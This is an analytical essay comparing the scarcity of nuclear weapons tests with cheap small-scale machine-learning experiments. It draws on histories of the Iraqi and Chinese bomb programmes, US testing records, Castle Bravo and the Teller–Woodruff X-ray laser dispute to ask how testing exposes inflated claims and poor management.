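# Fast experimental iteration in machine learning versus scarce nuclear tests

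## What does testing have to do with how well a weapons or AI project is run?

Nuclear weapons programmes and artificial intelligence developers both depend on tests because calculation alone cannot establish how the things they build will behave. A nuclear programme can explode a device and measure its yield, the energy it releases, but explosions are expensive and most programmes have had few of them. A company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots, trains the model it means to release in one long, expensive computation called the full-scale run. Before committing to it, engineers run many cheap small-scale experiments, using smaller models or less data. They extrapolate from the results with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. This method works only if results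 found at small scale transfer to full scale.

This difference in testing may affect how well people can manage such projects, because it affects how soon anyone can find out that the head of a project is wrong when they say a design works.

In 1985 Iraq's leading nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 people inside the programme knew they would miss the deadline, and there was a lot of shouting about it, but nobody told Saddam. When the scientists could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam put Kamel in charge of the bomb. In the autumn of 1990 Kamel reported that Iraq was on the threshold of nuclear weapons, which was untrue. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used archives and fieldwork to reconstruct these events in *Why Saddam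 and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016).

### Why nuclear projects fail

Iraq is also the leading case in a wider argument about management. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012), reports that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 failed outright. Its opening chapter counts 17 states that made a dedicated effort to get the bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and they took about 17 years on average. Iran's outcome was still open, and the other six had ended without a weapon, though Hymans puts a question mark beside Syria. He concedes that such lists are unreliable because states hide what they do, but the other available lists show the same trend. If the spread of knowledge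 and equipment had made bombs steadily easier to build, one would expect the opposite.

Hymans considers the obvious explanations, such as technical difficulty, weak political will, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and lack of money, and finds each useful but insufficient. He mainly blames rulers for undermining their scientists' professional autonomy. A bomb project needs many technical workers to do meticulous work for years. He argues that they do it well when they have ample resources, control their own work process and feel committed to the goal, usually out of national pride. Many rulers have relied on greed and fear instead. In a magazine article that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes, he describes the result as sloth, corruption and "endless blame shifting".

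The management style depends on the type of state. Hymans uses the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between legal-rational and neopatrimonial states. In a legal-rational state, rules and professional offices constrain what the ruler can do. A neopatrimonial state runs on personal loyalty to the ruler and has weak professional institutions, so little prevents the ruler from meddling in technical decisions. Real states fall on a range between the two. According to the chapter that sets out the theory, a leader's enthusiasm can help a project in either kind of state if it takes the form of inspiration and practical support, but it does harm when it turns into intrusive command.

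### Iraq and China

*You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Mark Hibbs's 2013 review of the book, summarises its account of Iraq. The project was making slow progress during the 1980s until Kamel took it over in May 1987. He abruptly switched uranium enrichment methods, exposed the programme to foreign scrutiny by buying on the black market, and intimidated scientists with unrealistic deadlines. Two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, he launched a crash programme. By the end of the war in 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and a billion dollars, and the new enrichment effort had accumulated no enriched uranium.

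China did far better than Iraq from a poor starting point. It began its project in 1955 and exploded a 22-kiloton device on 16 October 1964. Mao Zedong's China was also broadly a neopatrimonial state, so Hymans's chapter on China treats it as a crucial test of the theory. He attributes the project's success partly to General Nie Rongzhen, a gifted manager who shielded the scientists from political interference, and partly to a struggle inside the regime. The project advanced while a faction around President Liu Shaoqi, which favoured rules and professional administration, was dominant, and it ran into trouble when Mao's faction gained influence. The comparison with Iraq does not isolate the effect of management, because China's project also "greatly benefited from Soviet support", as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) notes.

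In McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a set of reviews with a reply by Hymans, Gaurav Kampani, then a doctoral student at Cornell University, disputed Hymans's reading of Iraq. He pointed out that Saddam left the scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they made little progress. He blamed the chief scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the project as an authoritarian, restricted contact between teams and insisted on an unproven technical choice over a proven one. Iraq was also short of skilled people and industry. On this view, a neopatrimonial state is necessary but not sufficient for failure.

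Hymans replied that this was a fair summary of his own position. He wrote that institutions create strong tendencies, which individuals can soften, as Nie did, or make much worse, as Kamel did. Saddam always controlled the scientists, but political control became suffocating only under Kamel. This answers the criticism that the theory is too rigid, but it explains less well why the project performed poorly before 1987, when it was fairly free to run itself.

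Historians disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the programme was starting to make progress after its reorganisation under Kamel, and that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. In Hymans's account, Kamel's takeover stifled the project. Both scholars have studied the record closely, and the dispute persists partly because Iraq never tested a device. In Hymans's data, success normally means a first successful nuclear test. North Korea, which began its project in 1980, did not attempt a test until 2006, and that test failed.

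Kampani also argued that political leaders are generalists who have to motivate and appraise their experts, but lack the knowledge to appraise them. Secrecy makes this worse because it removes a project from the institutions that would normally check its work. Bad management can therefore slow the work and, separately, hide the fact that it is slow. A test gives a leader who knows no physics some way to judge a physicist, but it does not directly remedy low morale or a shortage of engineers.

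Kampani also asked why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles, and with chemical and biological weapons, under the same regime. Ease of testing may partly explain the success with missiles, since engineers can fire one, see where it lands and fire another. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because China's submarine-launched missile could also be test-fired and, by Kampani's account, still took nearly two decades to complete after Mao's era ended.

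### Cost, delay, fidelity and audience

How much a test can do for a leader in Saddam's position depends on four of its properties.

The cost of each test determines how many a project can run, and so how many claims it can check separately. If one test uses much of the budget, a manager has to try many new ideas in it at once, and a failure then doesn't show which idea was at fault.

Delay is the time between a decision and the result that bears on it. When the result is years away, people have to judge progress by something else. *From T mazes to Labyrinths*, a paper on how organisations learn, models this by letting actors reinforce a step when it leads to a state they *believe* is a stepping stone towards the goal. This is sensible and probably unavoidable, but if the belief is wrong, people can spend years rewarding steps that bring the goal no closer. Iraq's scientists could promise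 an unspecified breakthrough in 1985 because nobody expected to check it for five years.

Fidelity is how closely a test matches the real thing in the respects that matter. Researchers quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation distinguish how realistic a flight simulator looks from its validity, meaning how well the skills it teaches carry over to the cockpit. They found that a simulator can have either quality without the other, and that a fairly crude simulator can teach some skills well. Similarly, a small training run need not resemble a large one in every way, as long as the particular result carries over.

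The last property of a test is who sees the result and whether they can act on it. On 16 October 1964, the officer in charge of the Chinese test reported to Premier Zhou Enlai over a direct telephone line from the test site, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The test was expensive and came nine years into the project, but the result reached the top of the government without passing through layers of officials.

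The staff of an enrichment plant can measure whether it has produced enriched uranium, without an explosion and long before a bomb is ready. By 1987 the people working on Iraq's project therefore had reasonably quick and accurate feedback, but they did not pass it on. Outsiders saw even less. *Spinning in place*, Hymans's chapter on Iraq, records that a senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency had praised the country's "exemplary" conduct under the Non-Proliferation Treaty shortly before the project came to light. US intelligence turned out to have been unaware of more than half of the project's major installations. A shortage of nuclear explosions therefore explains rather little about Iraq's difficulty, since more frequent tests would have helped Saddam only if someone had been willing to report the results.

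### Learning from rare events

After a decisive test, an organisation still has to work out what the result means. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from rare events. Members need to agree on an interpretation to act together, but the interpretation also needs to be correct, and agreement does not ensure that. After one successful explosion, everyone may agree that the theory, the design and the management were all sound, although a single success could owe a good deal to luck.

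March and colleagues review two ways to learn more from scarce experience. An organisation can experience a rare event more richly. A weapons laboratory, for example, could surround an explosion with instruments and have several groups interpret the records. An organisation can also simulate events that did not happen and learn from them. Neither method guarantees valid knowledge. Small-scale AI experiments belong with simulation in this scheme because they replace a rare, expensive event with a common, cheap one. Their value depends on how well they represent the original event, which running many trials does not by itself establish.

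### How many weak tests equal a strong one?

A calculation with invented figures makes the trade between the number of tests and their fidelity more exact. Suppose a true claim passes a full-scale test with probability 0.9, and a false claim passes with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Someone who began at even odds should now be 90 per cent confident.

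A small test is weaker evidence because most faults do not show up in it. True claims again pass with probability 0.9, but false ones pass with probability 0.8, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. It takes 19 independent passes to match one full-scale pass, since 18 multiply the odds by about 8.3 and 19 by about 9.4.

That number is a little optimistic, because even a true claim passes 19 small tests in a row only about 14 per cent of the time. Some tests will fail, and each failure halves the odds that the claim is true. If we average over passes and failures on a logarithmic scale, so that the evidence from each test can be added, it takes about 48 small tests to support a true claim as strongly as one full-scale test does, and about 40 to count as strongly against a false one. At one small test a day, 48 tests take seven weeks, which is still better for a manager than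 waiting a year for the full-scale result.

All of this assumes that the small tests err independently. Suppose instead that four out of five false claims have a fault that appears only at full scale. These claims pass each small test with probability 0.9, just as true claims do. The remaining fifth have visible faults and pass with probability 0.4. The average for false claims is still 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so a single small test is as informative as before. Repeated tests soon screen out the claims with visible faults and then add almost no information. The combined factor approaches 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 but never exceeds it, however many tests the project runs.

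| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One full-scale pass | 9 | 90% |
| One small pass | 1.125 | 53% |
| 19 small passes, independent errors | 9.4 | 90% |
| Any number of small passes, shared flaw | at most 1.25 | at most 56% |

An outsider has to know about the failures as well as the passes to get the full value of a test. If a leader ran ten independent full-scale tests and reported only that the design had passed a test, the report would multiply the odds that the claim is true by roughly 1.5 instead of 9, because even if the claim were false, the design would pass at least one of the ten about 65 per cent of the time.

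Two rival answers are compatible with this arithmetic. One is that AI developers match the table's third row. Their small-scale experiments are weak but plentiful, with errors different enough to cancel out, so they expose a badly run team or an inflated claim within weeks, long before anyone pays for a full-scale run. The other is that AI developers match the last row. The faults that ruin large projects appear only at large scale, thousands of small experiments all miss them, and an AI project depends on a few expensive trials, much as a nuclear programme did. Which is closer to the truth depends on how often small-scale results hold at full scale, whether the failures share a cause, and whether the people who see a bad result can and will report it.

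## How scarce were nuclear tests, and what filled the gaps between them?

Pakistan's nuclear programme relied on a few expensive tests, but the United States carried out far more. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 test explosions since 1945. The United States conducted about half of them, and it and the Soviet Union together conducted 85 per cent.

| Country | Tests | First | Last | Most in one year |
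|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945 | 1992 | 96 (1962) |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1949 | 1990 | 79 (1962) |
| France | 210 | 1960 | 1996 | 12 (1980, 1981) |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1952 | 1991 | 7 (1957) |
| China | 45 | 1964 | 1996 | 4 (1976) |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 | 2017 | 2 (2016) |
| India | 3 | 1974 | 1998 | 2 (1998) |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | 1998 | 2 (1998) |

The American total often appears as 1,054, which includes 24 tests that the United States and Britain conducted jointly in Nevada. The Department of Energy originally left them out of the American count and later added them. The table above lists them under Britain, so using 1,054 for the United States means reducing the British figure to 21, which leaves the world total unchanged.

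Counting rules matter more for countries with few tests. India reportedly set off three devices at once on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, and the list counts each day's explosions as one test. Pakistan's five simultaneous explosions on 28 May 1998 also count as one. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Weapons Tests, 1945-1998* (1998) uses the same rule. Its totals include 27 American and 116 Soviet "peaceful" explosions.

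Even these low counts overstate how often the countries could learn from a test. Pakistan's two tests came two days apart, which left almost no time to study the first result and change anything before the second. India tested once in 1974 and then not again for 24 years. Israel and South Africa are not in the table, although the Arms Control Association thinks there is strong evidence that a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was an Israeli test made with South African help.

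The superpowers tested more often. The United States averaged nearly two tests a week in 1962. That year was exceptional because it followed a pause in testing and came just before the 1963 treaty that drove most tests underground, but the country still conducted 11 to 18 tests a year throughout the 1980s.

American designers still had to compete for tests. The sociologist MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories for a 1995 study, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). Their interviewees put the number of good American designers in the late 1980s at between 50 and 70, which works out to roughly one test a year for every three to six of them. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule.

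### Cost and preparation time

An underground test was a large construction job. At the Nevada Test Site, workers drilled a shaft between 183 and 1,524 metres deep and lowered the device in a canister up to 61 metres long, packed with instruments. Brookings' *Nuclear testing at the Nevada Test Site* describes miles of cable running from the canister to recording stations on the surface. The cables had to transmit the measurements in the instant before the explosion destroyed everything in the shaft.

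Published figures for the cost of a nuclear test are less reliable than they look. *An Estimate of Sandia Resources for Underground Nuclear Weapons Effects Testing* (Bomber and Zeuch, 2003) puts the cost to Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American weapons laboratories, of taking part in a single new test at $76 million to $84 million. The estimate covers five experiments on how radiation affects components and materials, including about $22 million of one-off spending on computers, recording equipment and buildings. It excludes the nuclear device, the tunnel and the containment of the explosion, which Bomber and Zeuch assumed others would provide.

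The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* treats the Sandia figure as the price of a whole test and converts it to between $132 million and $146 million in today's money. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, gave NPR (2025) a "ballpark" of $140 million per test, which may come from the same misreading of the Sandia figure. Corey Hinderstein, a former senior official of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American warheads, estimated that even a simple test could cost upwards of $100 million, The Independent reported. A modern test with serious instruments would probably cost more than that, but these estimates are too rough to support an exact figure.

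Bomber and Zeuch expected work on some experiments to begin five and a half years before the explosion and continue for up to two years after it. During the testing era, Sandia coped with such delays by overlapping its tests. In the early 1990s it spent about $50 million a year on them and might have had three under way at once, in planning, execution or analysis. Overlapping tests let a laboratory get results fairly often, but it still waited years for the answer to any one question.

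A new nuclear test could be carried out sooner if it were meant only as a political signal, but it would teach designers less. Under current policy, the NNSA must be able to conduct a test with limited instruments within 36 months, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 2011 Department of Energy report estimated that a small test for political purposes would take six to ten months. In Science News' *Calls to restart nuclear weapons tests stir dismay and debate among scientists*, Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, said that answering a scientific question takes a lot of instrumentation, while a government that only wants to send a signal just has to make the ground shake.

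### Work between explosions

Weapons scientists did most of their work without nuclear explosions, even before the first one. MacKenzie describes a group of women at wartime Los Alamos, mostly scientists' wives, who spent weeks working through one mathematical model on hand-operated calculators. One woman added, another multiplied and another cubed, as on an assembly line. Other staff set off conventional explosives around inert material that stood in for the plutonium, recorded what happened with X-ray flashes and very fast cameras, and got less reassuring results than the model had given.

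The Soviet programme could not skip this stage, even though the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, later recalled that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments. They took four years after receiving Fuchs's material, slightly longer than the original American project.

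According to MacKenzie, every country that followed the United States seems to have succeeded in its first nuclear test, at least up to the mid-1990s. (North Korea's first test failed in 2006.) If designers had learned little from non-nuclear work, more first tests would probably have failed. But a programme can also make success more likely by waiting to test until its scientists are nearly certain, in which case the scarcity of tests slows the programme.

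From the late 1940s, digital computers took over the arithmetic. By the time of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews, a typical American computer program for weapons design, which designers called a code, had between 100,000 and a million lines. The physics was mostly well established, but the equations were too many and too entangled to solve exactly, so every code contained approximations. One interviewee thought that the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 per cent.

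Designers compensated by adjusting the codes to match the results of past tests. They did not use a new code until it could reproduce earlier explosions, and they regarded a prediction as "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes nobody could explain why a yield fell well short of the prediction, or why the code had got it right. Because the yield is a single total for the whole explosion, several different models could fit it, and a model that fitted one set of circumstances might be badly wrong in another. To find the causes, the laboratories devoted between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests to the physics of explosions rather than to particular weapons.

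Weapons designers relied on non-nuclear experiments and calibrated codes much as AI developers rely on small-scale experiments and scaling laws. The difference is one of degree. AI developers can run far more trials, and each small trial is still a complete training run, whereas a non-nuclear experiment has to leave out the nuclear explosion.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new type of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, code-named Castle Bravo, was expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, which made it the largest explosion the country ever set off.

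Radioactive fallout spread far beyond the area the planners had thought dangerous. It fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and American forces did not evacuate the people there until two or three days later. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The accident greatly strengthened the international campaign to stop nuclear testing.

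The designers had left one nuclear reaction out of the calculation because they expected it to contribute almost nothing, but under the conditions of the explosion it contributed a great deal. Earlier tests could not have revealed the mistake because none had used a weapon of this type. If an effect is close to zero in every case used to fit a model, the model can match all of those cases and still be wrong by the full size of the effect in a new one. More data of the same kind would have made the designers more confident without correcting the error.

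In principle, physicists could have discovered the problem without a full-scale explosion by studying the missing reaction on a tiny scale in a laboratory, but nobody thought the reaction important enough to study. A larger budget for small experiments would have helped only if someone had spent part of it checking things that everybody considered settled.

The same series of tests also produced a large error in the other direction. On 6 April 1954, the Livermore laboratory's first hydrogen bomb yielded less than a tenth of what was expected. The government had founded Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and the laboratory's first two tests of any kind, in the spring of 1953, had gone no better. After one of them, the tower that had held the device was still standing, and the staff tried to pull it down with a jeep before photographers from Los Alamos could take pictures of it, but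 they were too late.

Livermore had its first successful test in March 1955, two years after its first failure. A programme limited to two or three tests could hardly have let a laboratory learn from its failures in this way. Because the United States tested often and had two competing laboratories, a weak team's failures were quickly exposed to experts who had good reason to publicise them, and the team still got another chance.

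### Can designers do without explosions?

MacKenzie and Spinardi found that designers valued tests for more than calibrating the codes. Because theory was incomplete, codes were approximate and results were ambiguous, designers relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which small changes would matter. They learned it by working beside senior colleagues. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook and found it impossible.

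A test showed the designer and everyone else whether the designer's judgement was any good. This matters because leaders such as Saddam Hussein had difficulty appraising their experts. Senior designers reviewed the work of junior ones, but without tests nothing comparable would check the senior designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a long enough halt in testing could lose some design knowledge, which a later generation would have to reinvent. Bomber and Zeuch describe a similar loss on the experimental side. By 2003, half of the Sandia staff who had worked on the laboratory's last nuclear test, in 1992, had left, and much of what they knew about running one had never been properly written down.

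The designers had an interest in saying this. MacKenzie acknowledges that some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a comprehensive test ban, and that some may have come from an elite defending its occupation. The interviewees had also worked mainly on highly refined weapons, whose performance is more sensitive to small changes than that of simpler designs.

The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and has since relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme of inspections, experiments and simulation. Its subcritical experiments use chemical explosives to shock or compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists conduct them in tunnels nearly 300 metres below the Nevada desert, take X-ray images of the metal and use the measurements to check computer models. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hoagland described a supercomputer,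 El Capitan, that performs up to 2.79 quintillion calculations a second and runs full three-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons. Brumfiel's *As global tensions rise, so do fears of new nuclear testing* quotes Rob Neely, who heads weapon simulation at Livermore, calling the machine "the new test facility".

Many laboratory leaders regard this as sufficient. Jill Hruby, who ran the NNSA under President Biden, told Science News that there was no scientific reason to test and that scientists now understood the weapons better than ever. The three laboratory directors consider every year whether testing is needed, and Mason said they have so far concluded that it is not.

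Raymond Jeanloz, a geophysicist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best argument for this position. Explosive tests were so expensive and laborious that people designed them to succeed, so they were a poor way to prove a theory wrong. Scientists can repeat a laboratory experiment, change one setting at a time and make it fail on purpose to find out where failure begins. Jeanloz said that designers in the testing era never fully understood how energy passes from one stage of a weapon to the next, because they could ignore the question when a test succeeded, and that they had to work it out once they could no longer test.

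Others accept much of this but doubt that it can last. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, strongly disagrees that computers can answer everything, and points to uncertainty about how ageing plutonium behaves. The physicist Michael Frankel and colleagues argued in 2021 that past tests had produced too many surprises for anyone to trust simulation indefinitely. Yet Hecker thinks a test would do more harm than good, because other countries would follow and would have more to learn from testing. Frankel's group also advised against resuming tests under the circumstances at the time.

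The record since 1992 cannot settle whether simulation can replace nuclear tests. The arsenal has passed every annual assessment, but none of those assessments included a nuclear explosion, and the laboratories that certify the weapons also build the simulations. Jeanloz is surely right that explosions were a clumsy way to learn physics. But they were better at exposing errors that every expert shared, as Castle Bravo did, and repeated simulation is weakest at catching such errors.

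The substitute for nuclear tests has also been slow and badly run at times. Defense Daily's *NNSA Mismanaged Subcritical Explosive Testing Programs, GAO Finds* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found delays and cost overruns on two new machines for subcritical experiments. One, Scorpius, should begin operating in 2033. As of May 2023, the NNSA had no plan for an independent assessment of whether the technology for the other, Zeus, was ready, and the people building it intended to judge that themselves, according to an extract from the audit in The Cipher Brief.

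### The American debate since October 2025

In April 2025 Brandon Williams, President Trump's nominee to run the NNSA, told senators that he "would not advise testing" above the threshold of a self-sustaining chain reaction (Liang, 2025, *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*). Some analysts wanted the country at least to be ready to test, and that October Scheber (2025) urged the government to restore its ability to conduct a fully instrumented test within two years.

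On 29 October 2025, Trump announced an order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He told CBS two days later that without tests nobody really knows how the weapons will work, but he did not specify what kind of test he meant. *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said on 2 November that the plan was for "noncritical explosions", which test the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast. The Department of Energy was already doing such work.

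Opponents of explosive testing argued that the United States would gain less from it than its rivals would. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear weapons, said in Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* (2025) that only Russia and, to a much greater extent, China would learn much. China has conducted only 45 tests, so each additional one would add proportionately more to its calibration data. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agreed that the United States did not need to test immediately, but told NPR that compelling reasons might arise within months or years. His case rests largely on a test's deterrent effect rather than its scientific results.

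The US government accused Russia in 2019 of secretly resuming very small nuclear tests and suggested in 2020 that China might have done the same. Both countries deny breaking the norms of the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the accusations unsubstantiated and said such tests would do little to advance either country's weapons.

In the September essay *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026), by then head of the NNSA, described how laboratory scientists had used a commercial AI model, two supercomputers and 3D printing to produce a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon meets in flight. Williams hopes to develop new weapons in the same way, at a fraction of the usual time and cost. The approach could allow more and quicker trials of the parts that engineers can test without a nuclear explosion, but it does not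 reduce the old uncertainty about the explosion itself.

On 30 September 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a "decoupled" explosion, in which a cavity muffles the seismic signal, and that the United States suspects China of using this method. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

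## Did scarce tests let inflated claims about nuclear weapons survive?

A scientist whose next nuclear test is a year or more away can make large claims before that test can check them. In the early 1980s, physicists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, were working on an X-ray laser that would use the energy of a hydrogen bomb exploding in space to fire intense beams of X-rays at Soviet missiles. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the missile defence plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars". The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to found Livermore and had led the development of the hydrogen bomb, pushed to make the laser the centrepiece of the plan. Roy Woodruff, the senior manager in charge of the laser research, came to believe that Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood were promising the government far more than the evidence supported.

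### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

The X-ray laser project had little evidence to go on, with only two usable results in five years. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* describes a first attempt in September 1978, when an equipment failure prevented the physicists from taking the measurements they needed. A test in November 1980 succeeded. The sensors failed in March 1983, three days after Reagan's speech, and another test succeeded on 16 December.

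Six days after the December test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser. He reported that three factors measured in the test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and said he thought the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review for a member of Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), covers the letter and the dispute that followed.

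Woodruff drafted a correction within another six days. He wanted to replace Teller's phrase with "solid qualitative agreement" and to say that many physics questions remained open, that nobody had established a military use for the laser, and that it was not ready for engineering. The adjective mattered because Livermore judged its understanding of the physics by how well its computer models predicted a test. "Quantitative" meant that the results came close to the prediction and "qualitative" that they came less close. GAO found no agreed numerical cutoff between them, so two physicists could describe the same test differently without either misreporting a number.

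Woodruff did not send the letter because Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not do so. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who had already heard briefings on the programme and who, like others, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". That was probably true of Keyworth, but Batzel's reasoning relied on the reader to discount Teller's letter by the right amount, which a reader without a physics degree could hardly do.

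On 28 December 1984, Teller sent letters to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, mainly about a newer concept called Super-Excalibur. Theoretical calculations earlier that year had suggested that it might produce a beam far brighter than the goal set for Excalibur, Livermore's original design. Teller told Nitze that a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles rose into its field of view. The laboratory had begun experiments on possible components but had not conducted any nuclear tests of the concept.

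Woodruff drafted a second correction, dated 31 January 1985. He wrote that at current funding Livermore could not reach even Excalibur's brightness before the end of the century. About $150 million a year for several years might bring that goal within reach, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. He called a device that could stop the whole Soviet force "not impossible, but very unlikely."

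Batzel again preferred that the letter not go out. He told GAO that he had no problem with Woodruff's technical comments, but that Woodruff should not be discussing budgets with Nitze, because funding requests were supposed to go through the Department of Energy. He wanted Woodruff to make his point in person, which Woodruff did for about two hours on 7 February 1985. Woodruff later said he had ample opportunity to state his views, but he left Nitze nothing in writing. McFarlane received no correction, because Woodruff assumed Batzel would object to that letter too.

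The Department of Energy later asked two physicists to investigate. One of them, George Dacey, a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority, although the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had documented his views more fully. This seems too mild. Teller's optimism was in letters, which stay on file after officials have changed jobs and forgotten conversations, but Woodruff, who ran the programme, had put little of his objection in writing.

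### How far Teller stood from his colleagues

GAO's findings only partly vindicate Woodruff. In a memorandum of 13 January 1984 to Keyworth and other officials, Woodruff wrote that two of Teller's three factors were "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", which is, if anything, stronger than Teller's wording. He kept "solid qualitative agreement" for the third factor, and added that the laboratory needed more data before anyone could judge whether a weapon was feasible.

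Livermore's official estimates of when it would reach Excalibur's brightness also broadly supported Teller's timing. The estimates were based on budgets that never materialised, and the expected date slipped by a few years between June 1982 and February 1983. But the laboratory's managers, as well as Teller, were presenting these estimates to the White House. Soon after Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff and other officials began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in their own presentations, but GAO found no official statement that gave a date for achieving it.

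The auditors then asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme whether the disputed statements were accurate, and found no general agreement. Most of those who gave an opinion on Super-Excalibur's timing thought success within a few years was conceivable or not impossible, especially with considerable support. This is a weak endorsement, since Woodruff's view that it was "not impossible, but very unlikely" would also fit that description.

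GAO's auditors judged Teller's statements against the laboratory's official ones and did not try to determine whether either were correct. They showed that much of what Teller wrote resembled what his colleagues were saying, but this would also be true if the whole laboratory had been too optimistic.

The officials who received the claims told John Foster, the Department of Energy's other investigator, that they had not felt misled and that Teller and Wood had sounded like other experts promoting visionary technology. Foster was not a detached judge, since he had directed Livermore in the 1960s, but the remark is believable because officials who hear such promises from everyone would have no particular reason to question one more.

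In February 1986 a member of a House committee asked Batzel whether any quantitative data supported the desk-sized device. Batzel said there were none yet. He later told GAO that the laboratory had tested some aspects of Super-Excalibur, but that it also had no data refuting Teller's device. Both statements could be true, because testing parts of a concept need not show whether the whole would work. Scarce tests probably protected Teller's claims mainly by leaving critics without data to rule the device out, though they could still call it unlikely.

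### When the measurements were wrong

A completed test did not always give a reliable answer. On 23 April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, and gave figures for the laser's energy and efficiency that came from nuclear tests. Livermore later found that the underlying results were incorrect, but the head of the laser programme told GAO that the laboratory had believed the figures at the time.

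GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) confirms a problem with the instruments but rejects the term "design flaw", which press reports had used that autumn. The laser pulse interacted strongly with the device meant to measure it, which made the beam's absolute power uncertain. Livermore's scientists had raised doubts when they analysed the data, and staff reconfigured some of the equipment as a result. The laboratory presented results to the SDI office in June 1985 and gave another briefing in July with revised figures.

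That was a quick correction. The critics named in the press were participants in the programme or peer reviewers. They told GAO about problems that needed attention but generally supported the research. They questioned how powerful the device was, but none doubted that it had worked as a laser. Internal review seems to have corrected the measurements better than it corrected Teller's letters, perhaps because the programme's managers were responsible for the measurements. The Department of Energy's investigators concluded that Teller and Wood had been speaking as individual scientists, so nobody at the laboratory had a clear duty to correct them.

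On 28 December 1985, exactly a year after Teller's letters to Nitze and McFarlane, another nuclear test showed that the beam was dimmer than physicists had thought. Hecht reports that efforts to focus it, which hitting distant missiles would have required, also failed.

By then Woodruff had given up his post, having asked for reassignment in October 1985. In April 1987 he filed a formal grievance with the University of California, which managed Livermore. The public learned of it in October 1987, when someone mailed copies to a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* reports that when reporters asked which of Teller's statements were wrong, Woodruff answered, "You will never know", because the information was "legitimately classified". A university spokesman called the dispute a valid difference of opinion,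 and readers could not tell who was right.

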